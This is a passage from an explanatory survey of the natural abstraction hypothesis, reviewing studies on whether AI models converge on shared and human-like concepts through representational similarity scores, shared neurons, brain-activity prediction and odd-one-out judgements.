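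*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* develops this idea into a weaker alternative to Wentworth's hypothesis. It argues that learners converge on the same abstractions when they have similar data, pressures and constraints, and that the agreement can break when these change. The essay compares this to the evolution of body shape. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but evolved similar bodies because both needed to swim fast through water. Their shape also depends on having a spine, though, and squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same seas without one, look nothing like sharks.

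Some of the pressures toward shared concepts apply to every learner. Computation always takes resources, so a learner benefits from compressing what it knows. An exact physical description of an apple would have about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few numbers for its position and motion are often enough. The essay therefore predicts that even aliens would discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. If they lived at a similar scale to people, they would probably also have concepts like containers, tools and obstacles. They would need exposure to human data to acquire the concepts of chairs, money and promises.

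This ordering suggests that the shared concepts near the end of the list are the most fragile, because they depend on a shared culture as well as a shared physical world and so can diverge in more ways. The essay also cites adversarial examples as a sign that agreement can be shallow, and mentions a change in training that brings image classifiers closer to people.

Some readers doubted that the two hypotheses differ. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* observed that convergent wings would not exist without the physical laws that make flight possible, so the evolution of wings and the physics of flight are part of the same phenomenon. Another commenter thought the pressures to predict well and use few resources were nearly universal, and that a hypothesis requiring systems to have more in common than that would be too weak to be interesting. The difference still matters in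 practice, because new training methods should have little effect on human-like concepts if those two pressures are enough to produce them, whereas each major change in training could undo some of the agreement if more is needed.

### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when learners agree on concepts, it is almost entirely because the learners themselves are similar. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white camera, only the first will form a concept of blue, even if they have the same goals and look at the same world.

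The essay's most precise example is an imaginary game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. An agent moves a cursor and can flip the pixel beneath it. It earns a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. An agent with plenty of memory could store separate instructions for all 36 pixels and never need the idea of a "half". If training penalises long programs, grouping the pixels into halves becomes worthwhile. A second agent with the same limits earns points for white pixels around the outer rim and black pixels in the central four-by-four square, so it has a use for the concepts "rim" and "centre" but not for "top half".

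A defender of convergence could avoid such counterexamples by limiting the claim to learners with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. According to the essay, the claim would then be close to the trivial one that identical systems form identical concepts.

One defender replied in the comments that only the environment needs to be much the same. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once human science was good enough, so a more capable learner can make up for different senses. The defender agreed that the hypothesis would be false if different goals and constraints led capable systems to different concepts, but limited this to systems with fairly general abilities. A narrow agent may need only a few concepts, though they should still come from the same set that other agents use.

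Defenders of convergence argue that general systems would keep returning to the same natural abstractions because reasoning can't be both efficient and correct without them. A system could in principle avoid abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an exponentially large amount of computing power. It could also use a bad abstraction, but then it would make mistakes.

The defender also expects the stock of natural abstractions to be discrete, with definite gaps between them. This would give people a limited set of candidate proxies to look for. The commenter on Shah's newsletter who imagined shifting the edge cases of "bird" held the opposite view, that any useful concept has a great many near-variants that work almost as well. If that is correct, a list of candidates might have no natural end.

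In another reply, both pixel-game agents share a board, so the first has to learn about the rim and the centre to predict what the second will do. This answers the claim that agents with different goals must have different concepts, but it is less reassuring about what they will pursue. The first agent would understand the second's categories and still try to make the top half black. The same limit applies to Bushnaq's argument that a system has reason to represent human values.

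In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a defender of the hypothesis compared abstraction with physics. Aliens might write their physics in very different symbols, but it would have to be equivalent to human physics or make wrong predictions, except at the very large and very small scales where human physics is incomplete. The comparison works best for quantities that any good predictor needs. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* pointed out that distance is a much better candidate for a natural abstraction than the metre, which is a human convention.

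These replies explain why the cameras and the pixel game don't refute the hypothesis, but they also make it harder to test. Whenever a system lacks an expected concept, a defender can answer that the system isn't general enough yet. For a fair test, researchers would need to choose a measure of generality before they look at the system's concepts.

### From human text to automatically scored tasks

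Developers commonly train a language model to predict human text and then train it further by trial and error. In the second stage, the model attempts tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests.

Both hypotheses predict that the first stage will give the model many human concepts, since human writing is full of them. The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts that a model trained on other data about the same world, such as raw video, would learn many of the same concepts.

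The hypotheses disagree more about the second stage. If Wentworth is right, a new training method should not displace concepts that reflect the structure of the world. The model may add concepts for its new tasks, but capable models from different developers should add largely the same ones. People should also be able to learn these new concepts, unless the model is so large that the hardware exception applies.

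Under the convergent abstraction hypothesis, some concepts should survive reinforcement learning better than others. Arithmetic and physical objects remain useful to any learner with limited computing power. A model is more likely to lose concepts like "promise" and "good", because it shares them with people largely through having read what people wrote, and reinforcement learning no longer rewards it for predicting that writing. The essay gives more reinforcement learning after pretraining on text as a reason for concern about moral concepts in particular, although its author does not claim to know which hypothesis is true.

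The second stage also weakens one source of agreement between models. Most models learn from much the same writing in the first stage, but in the second each model learns from its own attempts, so an early habit affects what it tries next and small differences can grow. Reinforcement learning often gets stuck on a strategy better than close alternatives but not the best available. Two models could therefore earn similar scores with rather different concepts.

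Researchers could compare the two predictions by training two copies of one model on the same kind of mathematics, scoring one copy only on its final answers and the other on each step. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that both copies will acquire much the same mathematical concepts if they become capable enough. The convergent abstraction hypothesis allows their concepts to differ depending on the scoring. It is also harder to refute, because researchers can nearly always find some difference in training to explain a disagreement afterwards. A developer who accepts it would have to check the model's concepts again after the second stage, even if those concepts closely matched people's after the first.

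## Whether larger models come to resemble one another

Researchers can test part of the case for convergence by giving two models the same items and comparing their representations. If capable models share most of their features, a concept that people learn from one model should help them list candidate proxies for the next. People have to start again with every new model if each develops its own features.

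Researchers compare two models by checking which items each one represents as similar, because the numbers inside the models can't be compared directly. One model may represent a picture with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the tenth number in the first has no particular connection to the tenth in the second. Researchers have several scores for this comparison, and much of the dispute about convergence comes from differences between the scores.

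### Two ways to score similarity

*Mutual nearest neighbours* is a local score. For each item, a researcher finds the k other items with the closest representations in one model, then does the same in the other model. The score, from 0 to 1, is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists.

Suppose an image model processes photographs of five things, a language model processes their captions, and k is 2:

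| Item | Nearest two, image model | Nearest two, language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | wolf, poodle | poodle, sledge | 1/2 |
| Wolf | husky, poodle | husky, poodle | 2/2 |
| Poodle | husky, wolf | husky, wolf | 2/2 |
| Sledge | car, wolf | husky, car | 1/2 |
| Car | sledge, husky | sledge, poodle | 1/2 |

The average score is 0.7. A husky looks like a wolf, but texts about huskies often mention sledges, so the two models' lists of its neighbours differ by one item. With so few items, though, even random lists would score 0.5 on average, because each neighbour on one list has a 2 in 4 chance of being on the other. For n items and k neighbours per list, the chance score is k/(n−1).

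*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is a global score that uses every pair of items. For each model, the researcher makes a table of how alike the representations of each pair are, after subtracting the average representation. If the two tables are K and L, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of items i and j. The score is 1 when the tables are proportional to each other. Two models can have a high neighbour overlap and a low CKA if they agree about which things are close together but arrange the distant ones differently.

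### Small but increasing agreement

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) gave theoretical reasons to expect convergence and supported them with two sets of measurements. For the first, they tested 78 vision models on 19 classification tasks, grouped them by performance, and compared the models within each group on 1,000 photographs of places, with k set to 10. Models in the better-performing groups resembled one another more.

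This comparison does not separate the effects of capability and training data. Sixty-one of the 78 models were ResNets, an older type of network. One of these was untrained, and nearly all the others were trained on different image collections, some of them synthetic. The weaker models may therefore have differed from one another partly because they were trained on different images.

The second set of measurements compared vision models with language models, most of which had been trained on only images or only text. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. Each layer of a network represents the input differently, and nobody knew in advance which layers to compare, so the team compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of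 the vision models.

The agreement reached only 0.16, meaning that the models shared on average about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance for a single pair of layers. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference between the models. Some of it must come from the captions, which leave out most of what a picture shows, and agreement rose when the team used more detailed captions. Some content also has no counterpart in the other medium. One of their examples is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph.

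Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They switched to nearest neighbours because CKA also requires models to agree on how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That reason is sensible, but it means their evidence was mainly about local agreement, while their hypothesis was about a shared model of reality as a whole.

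### How size inflates the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can score higher on measures of similarity even when they have nothing in common.

Chance similarity under CKA tends to rise with width, the number of numbers a model uses to represent each item. More numbers produce more accidental correlations between two models, and CKA adds them up. Two sets of pure random noise, each with 1,024 numbers for each of 1,024 items, would have an expected CKA of about 0.5. With 8,192 numbers per item, it would be about 0.9. Real representations are less evenly spread than noise, so their chance scores are lower, but these still tend to rise with width. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance score for k neighbours among n items is k/(n−1), which does not depend on width. For ten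 neighbours among 1,024 items, it is just under 0.01.

The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two effects often add together.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by matching each image with a random caption, which destroys any real correspondence, and repeating the calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this hundreds of times to find a threshold τ that scores from random pairings exceed only about 5% of the time. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below the threshold. For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 would fall to 0.20, while a neighbour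 overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would fall only to about 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. Before the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correction reduced it to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01 for a version of CKA already adjusted for chance, but hardly changed for neighbour overlap, going from 0.85 to 0.84.

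After the correction, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, but the global scores no longer rose clearly with capability. Gröger and colleagues also found that the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how close those neighbours were. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

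### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on numerical degrees of similarity. Either difference could explain why their trends differ.

To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, which links all the items into one network with no loops and the shortest possible total length. They then counted the links that two models' trees shared. After the shuffling correction, this overlap generally rose with capability as well. When they also required the lengths of the links to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened, both for neighbours and for trees. They argue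 that models converge on which items belong together, near or far, and much less on distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the tree measure is less global than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this sharing increased with model size. The tree results therefore add only a little to the evidence from neighbours.

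### When the correction removes the trend

Shi and colleagues also questioned the correction. Layers differ in their *effective dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions in which their representations vary, and a layer with a higher effective dimension gets a higher CKA by chance. When a researcher shuffles the data and takes the maximum over all pairs of layers, the pair with the highest chance score largely determines the threshold, and it may not be the pair that produced the real maximum.

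Suppose a small model has a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10, so its corrected score is 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44. A larger model has a best CKA of 0.55, but one of its other layers has a high effective dimension and raises the threshold to 0.25. Its corrected score is 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. The correction has turned an increase into a decrease, even though chance similarity might not have risen at the layers that gave the best CKA.

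Shi and colleagues checked this in four families of language models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between the score and model size. The correlation is 1 if the score rises at every step up in size and −1 if it falls at every step. Correcting the maximum changed the CKA trend from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1 and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA. In Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, the trend fell only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.89. When the team chose the layers in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families.

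This reopens the question of global convergence without settling it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, too few to establish a reliable trend. Shi and colleagues also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to survive if they corrected each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it still reversed, so their explanation is incomplete. For the chance-adjusted version of CKA, the trend disappeared in Gröger and colleagues' study but changed by no more than 0.06 in the four families Shi and colleagues studied. One possible reason is that Gröger and colleagues calculated a single correlation across all families, while Shi and colleagues looked within each family.

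Trimming extreme values from the representations before comparing them, as Huh and colleagues did, could matter just as much. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, Shi and colleagues found trends with size of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with trimming, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. This is one family at one depth, but it shows that even the trend in neighbour overlap, which persisted after the shuffling correction, can depend on how researchers prepare the data.

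### Coarse and fine distinctions

Neighbour overlap also depends on the size of the test set. With 256 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photo might include any four-legged animal. With 16,384, they might all be dogs of a similar breed in a similar pose, so two models must make much finer distinctions to share neighbours. Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 at the smaller size to 0.0085 at the larger.

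Another study, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), had found a similarly sharp drop in the score and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the finer test. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of images, the score stays roughly stable. Chance overlap also falls as the test set grows, here from about 0.039 to 0.0006. The agreement on fine distinctions was therefore tiny in absolute terms but still about 14 times the chance level.

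The more two models have in common, the more slowly their overlap falls as the test set grows. Each doubling of the test set reduced the overlap by about a third for a vision model and a language model, by about 14% for two vision models, and by less than 1% for two copies of one Pythia model trained from different random starting points. This fits the view that similar training accounts for much of the agreement between models, although the faster fall for the vision and language models could also be because a picture and its caption contain different information.

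Fine distinctions matter most for enumerating possible proxy goals. Two models that both group dogs together may still use different features to tell one dog from another, and a proxy goal could depend on any of those features.

### Agreement before and after the decision

Most of these studies measure how models represent an input, but not what they then do with it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, examined both in language models solving 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Their main comparison covered 14 models, or 91 pairs.

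Usama and Chang divided each model into two stages. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's internal activity whether the model would answer correctly, and took the first layer at which the probe did better than chance as the decision point. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They concluded that models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently.

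They also found more agreement on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most models solved (0.830). Convergence on an accurate model of the world should produce the opposite pattern. Mathematics was the exception, with agreement of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that successful models have to use similar methods because few methods of doing arithmetic work, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the result.

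The high score before the decision point is weak evidence of shared learning. Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models, so much of the early agreement may come from the networks' similar design. The scores were also not corrected for the upward bias that occurs when representations are wide relative to the number of examples, and the test used only a few hundred problems. The drop after the decision point is harder to attribute to this bias because width usually stays the same throughout a language model, although effective dimension can vary from layer to layer.

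Usama and Chang then tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model would answer correctly, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information from the models' representations changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of their answers. A similarity score would count such information as agreement, even though the models barely rely on it. A proxy goal has to affect what a model does, so the later layers and the features a model uses are more relevant to proxy goals than the overall score.

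### Neurons that recur across models

Similarity scores compare whole representations, so they can't show whether two models share a particular feature. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared individual neurons, the units inside a network. They gave two separately trained models the same text or images and looked for pairs of neurons whose activity rose and fell together. They counted a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match in the opposite model, and they call the neurons in these pairs *Rosetta Neurons*.

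The number of shared neurons grew with model size, roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. This held in language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. Untrained networks had few shared neurons and no such trend. Because the power is less than one, shared neurons made up a smaller fraction of all neurons in larger models. At a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about ten times as many shared ones, so the fraction would fall to about a fifth of what it was.

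The two groups also became less alike as models grew. The shared neurons became more selective, each tending to respond to one recognisable kind of thing, and more of them specialised in areas such as code and mathematics. The other neurons remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues suggest that a larger model has room to give more of its important features a neuron each, and that these features are the ones that recur in other models. The number of less important features grows faster, and each network represents them as its own mixtures spread over many neurons.

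Both sides of the dispute can find support in this. People who expect convergence would predict the growing set of selective, shared neurons, which should make the most important features easier to find. But the rest of the network grows even faster, and features without names could go unnoticed there. Neurons that don't match could still carry shared features, because two models could represent exactly the same features and mix them differently. The study therefore shows that a growing part of each model is hard to compare neuron by neuron, but it doesn't show how much of that part is foreign to other models or to people.

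### What models could agree on

Even if two models' representations matched perfectly, the match would not show what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses the *disjunction problem* from the philosophy of mind to make this objection to the Platonic hypothesis. If an internal state occurs whenever either of two things is present, its activity alone doesn't determine whether it represents the first, the second or "one or the other". Scores based on how representations vary together can't resolve this. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so two agents' representations could match on every training level whether both had learned about coins, both had learned about the ends of levels, or each had learned about a different one.

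Growing agreement between models therefore does not show that people can describe their features. Two image models might both group photographs by a subtle texture pattern that no person has noticed, and their neighbour lists could still match exactly, with a CKA of 1. Training on similar data would make this more likely. A developer who used one model to check the other could then miss a proxy goal based on that texture, because the models would agree on every photograph.

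## Whether larger models come to resemble people

Comparing models with people is a more direct way to find out whether people could describe the models' features. Researchers have studied whether larger models resemble people more closely, using word ratings, recordings of brain activity and judgements of which pictures are alike.

### Ratings of what words mean

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had five language models and 20 people rate the same 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs. They rated each word on ten dimensions of meaning: perception, movement, space, time, social content, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive. "Airport", for example, scored high on space, and "marriage" on social content. The models, in the team's order of size, were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.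 OpenAI has not published the sizes of its GPT models, so the team relied on outside estimates and treated the ranking as a rough guide to capability.

Higher-ranked models related the ten dimensions to one another in a more humanlike way. The ranking accounted for about 16% of the variation in how closely a model matched an individual rater. When each dimension was considered separately, agreement with people rose with the ranking on all but emotion and animacy.

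The words came from eight stories, and Hong and colleagues also used the ratings to study brain activity when one person tells a story to another. They recorded the speaker with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces, and then recorded 22 listeners as they heard the same stories. They predicted the speaker's brain activity from the word ratings, then used that predicted activity to predict each listener's. If ratings for space, for example, improve the second prediction, they capture something about meaning that the speaker and the listener share.

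Overall, every model's ratings worked about as well as the human ratings. The dimensions behind the totals differed, however. For each one, the team calculated

overlap = (variance explained by the human ratings alone) / (variance explained by the human ratings plus the model's rating).

If the human ratings explain 4% of the variation in a listener's brain activity, and adding a model's emotion ratings raises this to 5%, the overlap is 4/5, or 0.8. It would be 1 if the model's ratings added nothing. Overlap rose with the ranking on eight dimensions but not on emotion or causality, and it was lowest for emotion. The ranking accounted for 39% of the variation in average overlap.

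These trends are based on only five models. The study's very small p-values come from comparing the same five with each of 20 raters or 22 listeners, which does not make up for having so few models. Much of the rise is also a jump between GPT-3.5 and the other four models, each of which was significantly closer to people in the word ratings. In the brain data, DeepSeek-V3 was in the top group with GPT-4.1, although it was second from the bottom in the ranking. The models also differ in their training data and later tuning, so size may not have produced the trends.

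Hong and colleagues suggest that emotion lags behind because people learn about it through their bodies and relationships, which text conveys only in part. The scoring may also have contributed. The emotion scale ran from −6 to +6, and the team later converted it to run from 1 to 7 like the others. The average word had a human emotion rating of 0.3, which becomes about 4.1 on the new scale, whereas the averages for time and causality were both 1.4. A signal that stays near 4 whenever the speaker says a noun or verb mostly records when those words occur, so it would look much the same whichever model's ratings were used. The conversion can't explain why the higher-ranked models' emotion ratings were no closer to people's, because rescaling doesn't change a correlation.

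If the shortfall is real, it affects concepts that many intended goals depend on. A model meant to avoid distressing anyone must recognize living things and their feelings, and its concept of distress might differ from the human one, as Hewitt and colleagues expect of "sentiment". But people have names for emotion and animacy, so a tester would at least know which concepts to test.

### Predicting brain activity from a model's internals

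Hong and colleagues compared people with the models' answers. Most brain studies use the models' internal representations instead. A person reads or listens to a text while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, a sign of neural activity, in thousands of small regions of the brain. The researcher gives a model the same text and fits a formula for each region,

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

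where the x's are the numbers in the model's representation and the w's are weights. The correlation between predicted and actual responses to new text is the model's *brain score*.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023, 22 of which used this kind of formula. Several found higher scores in larger models. In one, by Antonello and colleagues, the score rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size raised it by roughly the same amount. Lin and colleagues, however, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. Once they accounted for width, larger models did not match the brain better, and training may even have contributed less in larger models. A wider model gives the formula more numbers to work with, so the formula can fit the brain data better even if the model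 has learned nothing more about language.

The review interprets the evidence as support for convergence between models and brains, although it acknowledges that neither model size nor skill at predicting words fully explains the scores. Lin and colleagues' result suggests that the review overstates the case for convergence. So does another study in the review, by Hosseini and colleagues, in which models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

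AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, removed the advantage of wider models by taking 128 units from every model. They chose the units that responded most selectively to sentences, which is also how neuroscientists locate the brain's *language network*, a group of regions specialised for language. They compared eight Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), with five sets of brain recordings at 34 points in the models' training.

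The models' match to human brain activity barely changed over the first 128 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training. It then rose sharply, peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or declined over the rest of training, which ended at about 300 billion. Among the fully trained models, the average match was lower at 6.9 billion parameters than at 1 billion. A newer model, SmolLM2-360M, scored an average of 0.50 after 250 billion tokens and 0.54 after 4 trillion. A score of 1 means that the model predicts a person's brain activity as well as other people's brain activity does.

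This levelling-off doesn't show that the models had moved away from human concepts. The match followed the models' command of grammar much more closely than their knowledge of the world or their reasoning, both of which kept improving after the match levelled off. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network deals mainly with the form of language. If so, there is no reason to expect a model that has mastered grammar to resemble this part of the brain more closely when it learns chemistry. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) gives some support to their interpretation. It reports that a difference in how well a model predicts activity in the brain's two hemispheres emerged between 5 and 13 billion training tokens, just as the model began to write well-formed prose, and did not follow the model's scores in mathematics or common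 sense.

A better test would compare capable models with the brain regions that people use for reasoning or for understanding other minds. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not attempt this because the texts used in the available brain recordings don't engage those regions reliably enough.

Their data on reading times are more relevant to what happens beyond human level. In an earlier experiment, 180 people read stories one word at a time at their own pace, slowing down at difficult words. AlKhamissi and colleagues checked whether the models also predicted those words poorly. Early in training, models that matched the brain better also matched the reading times better. After about 2 billion tokens this correlation weakened, and in the larger models it later became negative. Language models eventually predict the next word better than people can, and the team attributes the models' declining match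 with human reading times to statistical patterns that people don't use.

This is one of the few measurements of models passing human level at a skill, and it fits the final fall in Olah's curve. But the skill is narrow, and the decline might not involve any concepts that people lack. A model that has memorised thousands of rare surnames would easily predict a name that makes a reader pause.

### Newer models and a larger survey

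The same levelling-off appears in more recent models. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1 to 14 billion parameters from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families against fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories. Models with about 3 billion parameters did as well as those with 7 to 14 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion and 14-billion models had the same average score, 0.07 above the 1.5-billion model's. But each model received at most the 20 preceding words at any point, so a larger model could not have benefited from a better grasp of the whole story.

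Oota and colleagues also compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely or by deleting the smallest ones. Compression made the models worse at tests of grammar and of how sentences fit together, yet most methods left the brain score almost unchanged. This result is hard to reconcile with AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that the match follows grammar. It also suggests that the brain score is not very sensitive. If it hardly changes when a model loses some of its grasp of grammar, it is unlikely to reveal that a model has gained an unfamiliar concept.

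The strongest evidence of growing resemblance comes from *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compared 36 language models and 594 vision models with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. The language models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were given captions. Models that did better on standard tests also resembled the brain more, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Resemblance increased more slowly as performance improved, although for language models a curve with this slowdown fitted the data only slightly better than a straight line.

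Shen and colleagues measured similarity with CKA, the global score that tends to rise by chance in wider models. More capable language models are usually wider, so part of the 0.89 correlation may be an artefact. AlKhamissi and colleagues rejected CKA for their own recordings because it scored random strings of tokens about as highly as real text, and untrained models above trained ones. Those recordings were of people reading and listening, so the problem may be less severe for people viewing photographs. Even so, a CKA correlation needs a correction for width before it can count for more than the flat trends researchers find when they control for width.

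Brain scores have other weaknesses. When AlKhamissi and colleagues fitted a formula on some sentences of a passage and tested it on others, the raw scores were about twice as high as when they held out whole topics for testing. Untrained models scored about half as well as trained ones. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that researchers have no criterion for telling whether a model that predicts brain activity shares a mechanism with the brain or merely correlates with it.

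### Choosing the odd picture out

Vision researchers often use a simpler measure. People look at three pictures and choose the one least like the other two. The candelabra is the obvious choice when the other pictures show a cat and a dog, but people disagree when they show a knife and a table. To get a model's choice, researchers find the two pictures whose representations in the model are most similar and take the third.

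Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared a wide range of vision models with 1.46 million choices by 5,301 people, who picked the odd one out of three pictures. Since people disagree about some sets of pictures, no model could match more than about 67% of the answers, and guessing would match a third. Adding parameters made no difference to how often models agreed with people. The correlation between this agreement and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, was only 0.10. The training data and objective mattered much more than the size or design of the network.

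The team then fitted a linear transformation to each model, which reweights and combines the numbers in its representations, and tested it on pictures not used in the fitting. This substantially improved the match with people's choices, so the models already contained much of the relevant information but weighted it differently. The best models, which had learned from captioned images or from a very large image collection, reached between 60% and 61.5% agreement. Captioned collections of 400 million and 6.6 billion images produced about the same result, and Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap. The models did well on food and animals but worse on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty.

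*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) complicates the earlier finding on size. It reports that models with more parameters were better at predicting the choices people made while learning from images. The paper suggests that its tasks required more thought than similarity judgements do. If so, the effect of scale may depend on the task. DreamSim, a method designed to make models more human-like, made them worse at predicting people's choices in these tasks. Evidently, a change that brings a model closer to people on one measure can move it further away on another.

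Training models specifically to resemble people has produced the clearest improvement. *When AI “thinks” like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, describes AligNet, a method the institute developed with Google DeepMind, the Technical University of Berlin and another Max Planck institute. Ordinary vision models often miss the connection between things that are related in meaning but look different, such as a kettle and a teacup. AligNet retrains them to reflect human judgements of similarity.

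*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, later published in *Nature*) reports that this retraining brought every model tested closer to people. On one of three sets of odd-one-out questions, the retrained models agreed with the majority answer more often than people agreed with one another (89.21%). The models improved less on fine distinctions than on coarse ones. The comparisons between models showed a similar pattern, with much more agreement about broad categories than about details.

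AligNet's success fits the view that shared concepts depend on shared training. Muttenthaler and colleagues' larger models matched people no more closely than their smaller ones, whereas models retrained on human judgements consistently improved. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, the retraining reorganised representations in many layers and made the models less of a "black box". This suggests that it changed more than their final answers. But the models were both trained and tested on human judgements, so high scores are to be expected and do not show that the retraining removed any feature the tests fail to detect.

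### How current the evidence is

None of these studies tested a frontier model released in 2026. The most recent frontier model they tested is GPT-4.1, from 2025, and Hong and colleagues could study only its answers because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to its internals. Researchers who need internal representations have to use openly released models. The largest model in Oota and colleagues' study had 14 billion parameters, and the largest in Shen and colleagues' had 72 billion. The Pythia models date from 2023, and Muttenthaler and colleagues' vision models are older.

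The gap in training is more serious than the gap in size, because the two main accounts of convergence disagree most about the effects of later training on automatically scored tasks. The Pythia models had no such training, and Oota and colleagues deliberately chose models that had not been further trained to follow instructions. The review by López-Cardona and colleagues covers instruction tuning, in which a model learns from many tasks phrased as requests. In one study, instruction tuning improved the match with brain activity by an average of 6%, while another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. But instruction tuning is very different from weeks of trial and error on mathematics and code, where a model might develop methods that appear nowhere in human writing.

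### Tests built from human items

All these measures start from human concepts or language. Muttenthaler and colleagues' main set of pictures shows 1,854 kinds of object, chosen because each has an English name and people can easily identify it in a photograph. Hong and colleagues chose their ten dimensions before collecting any ratings. The brain studies used ordinary sentences and stories. Such tests are good at revealing that a model lacks a human concept or gives it unusual weight, but much worse at detecting concepts that the model has and people lack.

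Suppose a model represents each picture with three numbers: how animal-like the object is, how man-made it is, and some property x that people have no word for. If x is 2 for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, the model represents them as (1, 0, 2), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). The cat and the dog have identical representations, so the model picks the candelabra as the odd one out, just as people do, even though it uses a feature they lack.

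Suppose x is 0 for the cat and 2 for the other two. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between two representations, is 0.45 for the cat and the dog but 0.80 for the dog and the candelabra. The model therefore picks the cat, and its agreement with people falls. A researcher could not tell from the lower score whether the model has an extra feature or just represents animals poorly. If the researcher then fits a linear transformation to human answers, the transformation can give x a weight of zero. The model then picks the candelabra again, and the evidence of x disappears.

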